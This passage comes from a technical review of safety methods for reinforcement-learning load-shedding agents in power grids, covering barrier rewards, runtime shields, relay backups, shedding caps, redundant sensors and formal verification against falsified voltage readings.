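where V_min is the voltage that the standard requires at that moment and c₄ is a fixed weight. For a single bus that must be at 0.90 p.u., the barrier takes these values:

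| Voltage | Barrier B |
|---|---|
| 1.00 p.u. | 100 |
| 0.95 p.u. | 400 |
| 0.91 p.u. | 10,000 |
| 0.89 p.u. | 10,000 |
| 0.85 p.u. | 400 |

Both studies used the 39-bus system and trained the agents by augmented random search. This method makes random changes to the neural network's weights, simulates emergencies with each variant, and moves the weights towards the variants that scored best. The training set had nine scenarios, with faults at bus 4, 15 or 21 lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, an agent trained by the same search without safety terms left buses 7, 8 and 18 below 0.90 p.u. at the half-second deadline. Buses 8 and 18 also missed the deadline for reaching 0.95 p.u. With either safety method, all four monitored buses recovered as required. The safer agents also did better after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set.

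These results are encouraging, but they come from only two faults, and the comparisons show voltages without the amount of load cut. The missing load figures matter because *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) notes that barrier methods tend to be too conservative, which in load shedding would mean cutting more load than necessary. The table shows the incentive to do so, since the barrier at 1.00 p.u. is a quarter of its value at 0.95 p.u., although both voltages meet the requirement.

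Vu and colleagues also argue that the barrier keeps voltages within the limits "almost surely", meaning with probability one. They reason that training increases the expected reward, so the reward cannot fall to minus infinity, and voltage therefore cannot cross the limit. This argument holds only if voltage cannot jump from above the limit to below it.

The evidence for safety comes from the simulations rather than the proof, because in practice voltage can skip the barrier. The simulation moves in steps, and the voltage requirement itself jumps. Just before the half-second mark, a bus at 0.85 p.u. is 0.05 above the requirement of 0.80, so the barrier's value, B, is 400. A moment later the requirement is 0.90 and the bus is 0.05 below it, but B is still 400. The ordinary reward still penalises the shortfall, so training discourages it.

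### Why a safety check needs true readings

Neither safe-learning study tested false readings, and the safety terms would not help directly against them. The simulator calculates the barrier from true voltages during training. After training, only the network is used, and it chooses load cuts based on whatever readings it receives. If an attacker changes the readings, the agent may choose cuts that were never evaluated in training for the grid's true state, so the argument for safety no longer applies. Training with a safety margin might still help by accident, because an agent that normally restores voltage to 1.00 p.u. has more room for error than one that stops at 0.95.

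A safety check that runs during operation is stronger in principle than a penalty in the reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) argues that such a penalty only discourages unsafe actions. Its shield predicts the effect of each proposed action on a simulated transmission grid and blocks any action that would overload a line. The shield reduced the highest line loading and let the simulated grid run for longer. For load shedding, it would also have to block inaction, because the recovery-targeted attacks make the agent do nothing.

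A shield predicts from measurements, so false readings that mislead the controller can also mislead the shield. If the true voltage is 0.85 p.u. but the reading is 0.91, it passes a check against a minimum of 0.90. Adding a margin to the minimum prevents this if no reading can be wrong by more than ε, because a measured voltage of at least V_min + ε then ensures that the true voltage is at least V_min.

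The margin can cause needless load shedding, because an attacker can also lower the readings and make true voltages of up to V_min + 2ε look inadequate. With a minimum of 0.90, this affects voltages up to 0.92 if ε = 0.01 and up to 1.02 if ε = 0.06, a range that includes the voltages of a healthy grid. The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes readings by more than ε, and nothing physical prevents that.

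Some research on attacks assumes that the controller receives accurate readings. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that uses batteries to bring voltages and line flows back within limits after attackers have reduced generator output. During training, the method converts each proposed action into one that satisfies the constraints. The controller responds in 0.21 milliseconds, but it is responding to a real change in the grid that it can observe.

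### Relays as a backup

A utility could keep conventional under-voltage relays in service as a backup to a learned agent. The relays would cut load if voltage stayed low for too long, whatever the agent did. Their lack of communication, normally a weakness, would help during an attack because false data sent to the central agent would not reach a relay that measures voltage with its own instruments.

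The project with PacifiCorp tested a scheme that switches between a learned controller and fixed rules, but not under attack. No known study has tested such a scheme while feeding the learned controller false readings.

The main difficulty with using relays as a backup is timing. If they act as quickly as the agent, both may cut load for the same voltage dip, but if they wait, more motors stall. A relay set to 0.90 p.u. and 0.5 seconds would act at about the time the standard requires voltage to be back at 0.90 p.u., so the grid would miss that deadline even if the backup worked. The relays might also cut too little load. In the 2019 scenario with a fault at bus 3, relays alone had not restored voltage after three seconds. They would probably reduce the harm from a successful attack but not eliminate it. They would not help against needless shedding, because a relay cannot reverse the agent's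 cuts.

The backup must also be independent of the agent's decisions. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* describes an agent that adjusts the thresholds of existing voltage protection. The paper proves that the game between the attacker and the agent has an equilibrium, and presents this as assurance that the agent can counter any load-altering strategy in the model. False readings sent to the agent are a different threat. They could lead it to lower a threshold so far that the relay never acts, unless engineers fix a minimum in advance.

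### Limits on how much the agent may cut

Limits on actions address unnecessary load shedding. Published load-shedding agents already have a limit on each decision, typically 20% of a bus's original load. This slows a mistaken cut but does not limit its total size, because an agent that decides every 0.1 seconds can shed a bus's entire load in half a second.

Capping the total load the agent can shed would limit the damage from a false alarm. If the agent could cut no more than 30% of the roughly 890 MW at the three controlled buses, a false alarm could disconnect at most about 267 MW. But the cap might also block a necessary cut in a severe emergency. Engineers could set it using simulations of the worst faults they plan for, and leave any further shedding to the relays.

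The attack experiments give indirect evidence on limiting how much load an agent can shed in a single decision. The DQN agent could cut at most 20% of a bus's load at a time and the SAC agent up to 50%, and recovery-targeted attacks caused failures in both. This is expected, because a maximum cannot make an agent shed more. No known study has varied these limits, or added a limit on total shedding, while attacking a load-shedding agent, so their value against needless cuts can so far only be calculated.

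### Independent measurements

If a controller receives the same voltage from several instruments over separate channels, an attacker has to falsify more than one. If two readings are 0.85 p.u. and a false third is 0.91, the controller can use the middle value, 0.85. With only two readings, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which is right. Always trusting the lower one would prevent missed load shedding but make it easier for an attacker to trigger needless shedding. Three channels for each of the four monitored buses would mean twelve channels, and they would not help if the attacker altered the data after the channels merged.

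No known study has tested this defence on a learned load-shedding agent under attack. Song and colleagues' ensemble of small networks, each reading one bus, relies on similar redundancy, but they tested it on stability assessment.

A controller can also compare measurements with a model of the equipment. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, attach a detector to each generator. It estimates 19 quantities, such as currents, voltages and rotor angle, and predicts the generator's output power from them. It raises an alarm if the difference between the predicted and measured output grows too large over a short period. A learned agent receives these differences as part of its input and decides which protection schemes to trigger. Applying the idea to load shedding would require a model of stalled air-conditioner motors, whose number and condition the utility does not measure. An inaccurate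 model could make a real fault look like false data, and an alarm that blocked shedding would then have the same effect as a successful attack.

### Proving that the agent will act

Formal verification tries to prove a property for every input in a range, instead of testing selected inputs. For load shedding, a useful property would be that the agent still cuts load whenever each reading is within ε of its value in a given low-voltage state. A proof of this would cover every attack that stays within ε, including attacks not yet known.

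The calculation is easy for the 40-reading agent. At a true voltage of 0.85 p.u., the proof fails for errors of up to 0.01, because errors that large can stop the agent from shedding. With errors of up to 0.005, the agent is certain to shed, because its lowest possible score is 0.065, above the threshold of 0.05.

A neural network is harder to verify because many of its units pass on a positive sum but replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's sum could be either positive or negative within the range of inputs, the verifier has to check both cases. A network with 512 hidden units, like the 2019 agent's, could in theory require 2⁵¹² cases if its units are of this type. When ε is small, most units' sums stay positive or stay negative across the whole range, so the actual number of cases may be manageable.

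Maiti and Dey check their protection agent, whose possible actions include under-frequency load shedding, by following a set of possible observations through the network layer by layer. They then test whether the outputs overlap with an unsafe set, defined as frequencies outside 58 to 62 Hz. However, the network's outputs are commands, not grid frequencies. Connecting the two requires a model of how the grid responds to each command, which the published algorithm does not include, so the check does not establish that the frequency will stay within the range.

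No known study has formally verified an under-voltage load-shedding agent against false readings. A proof for single decisions looks like a realistic first step. Proving that voltage recovers would be harder, because the proof would have to cover the agent and the grid together over dozens of decisions, and motors may stall at any of them.
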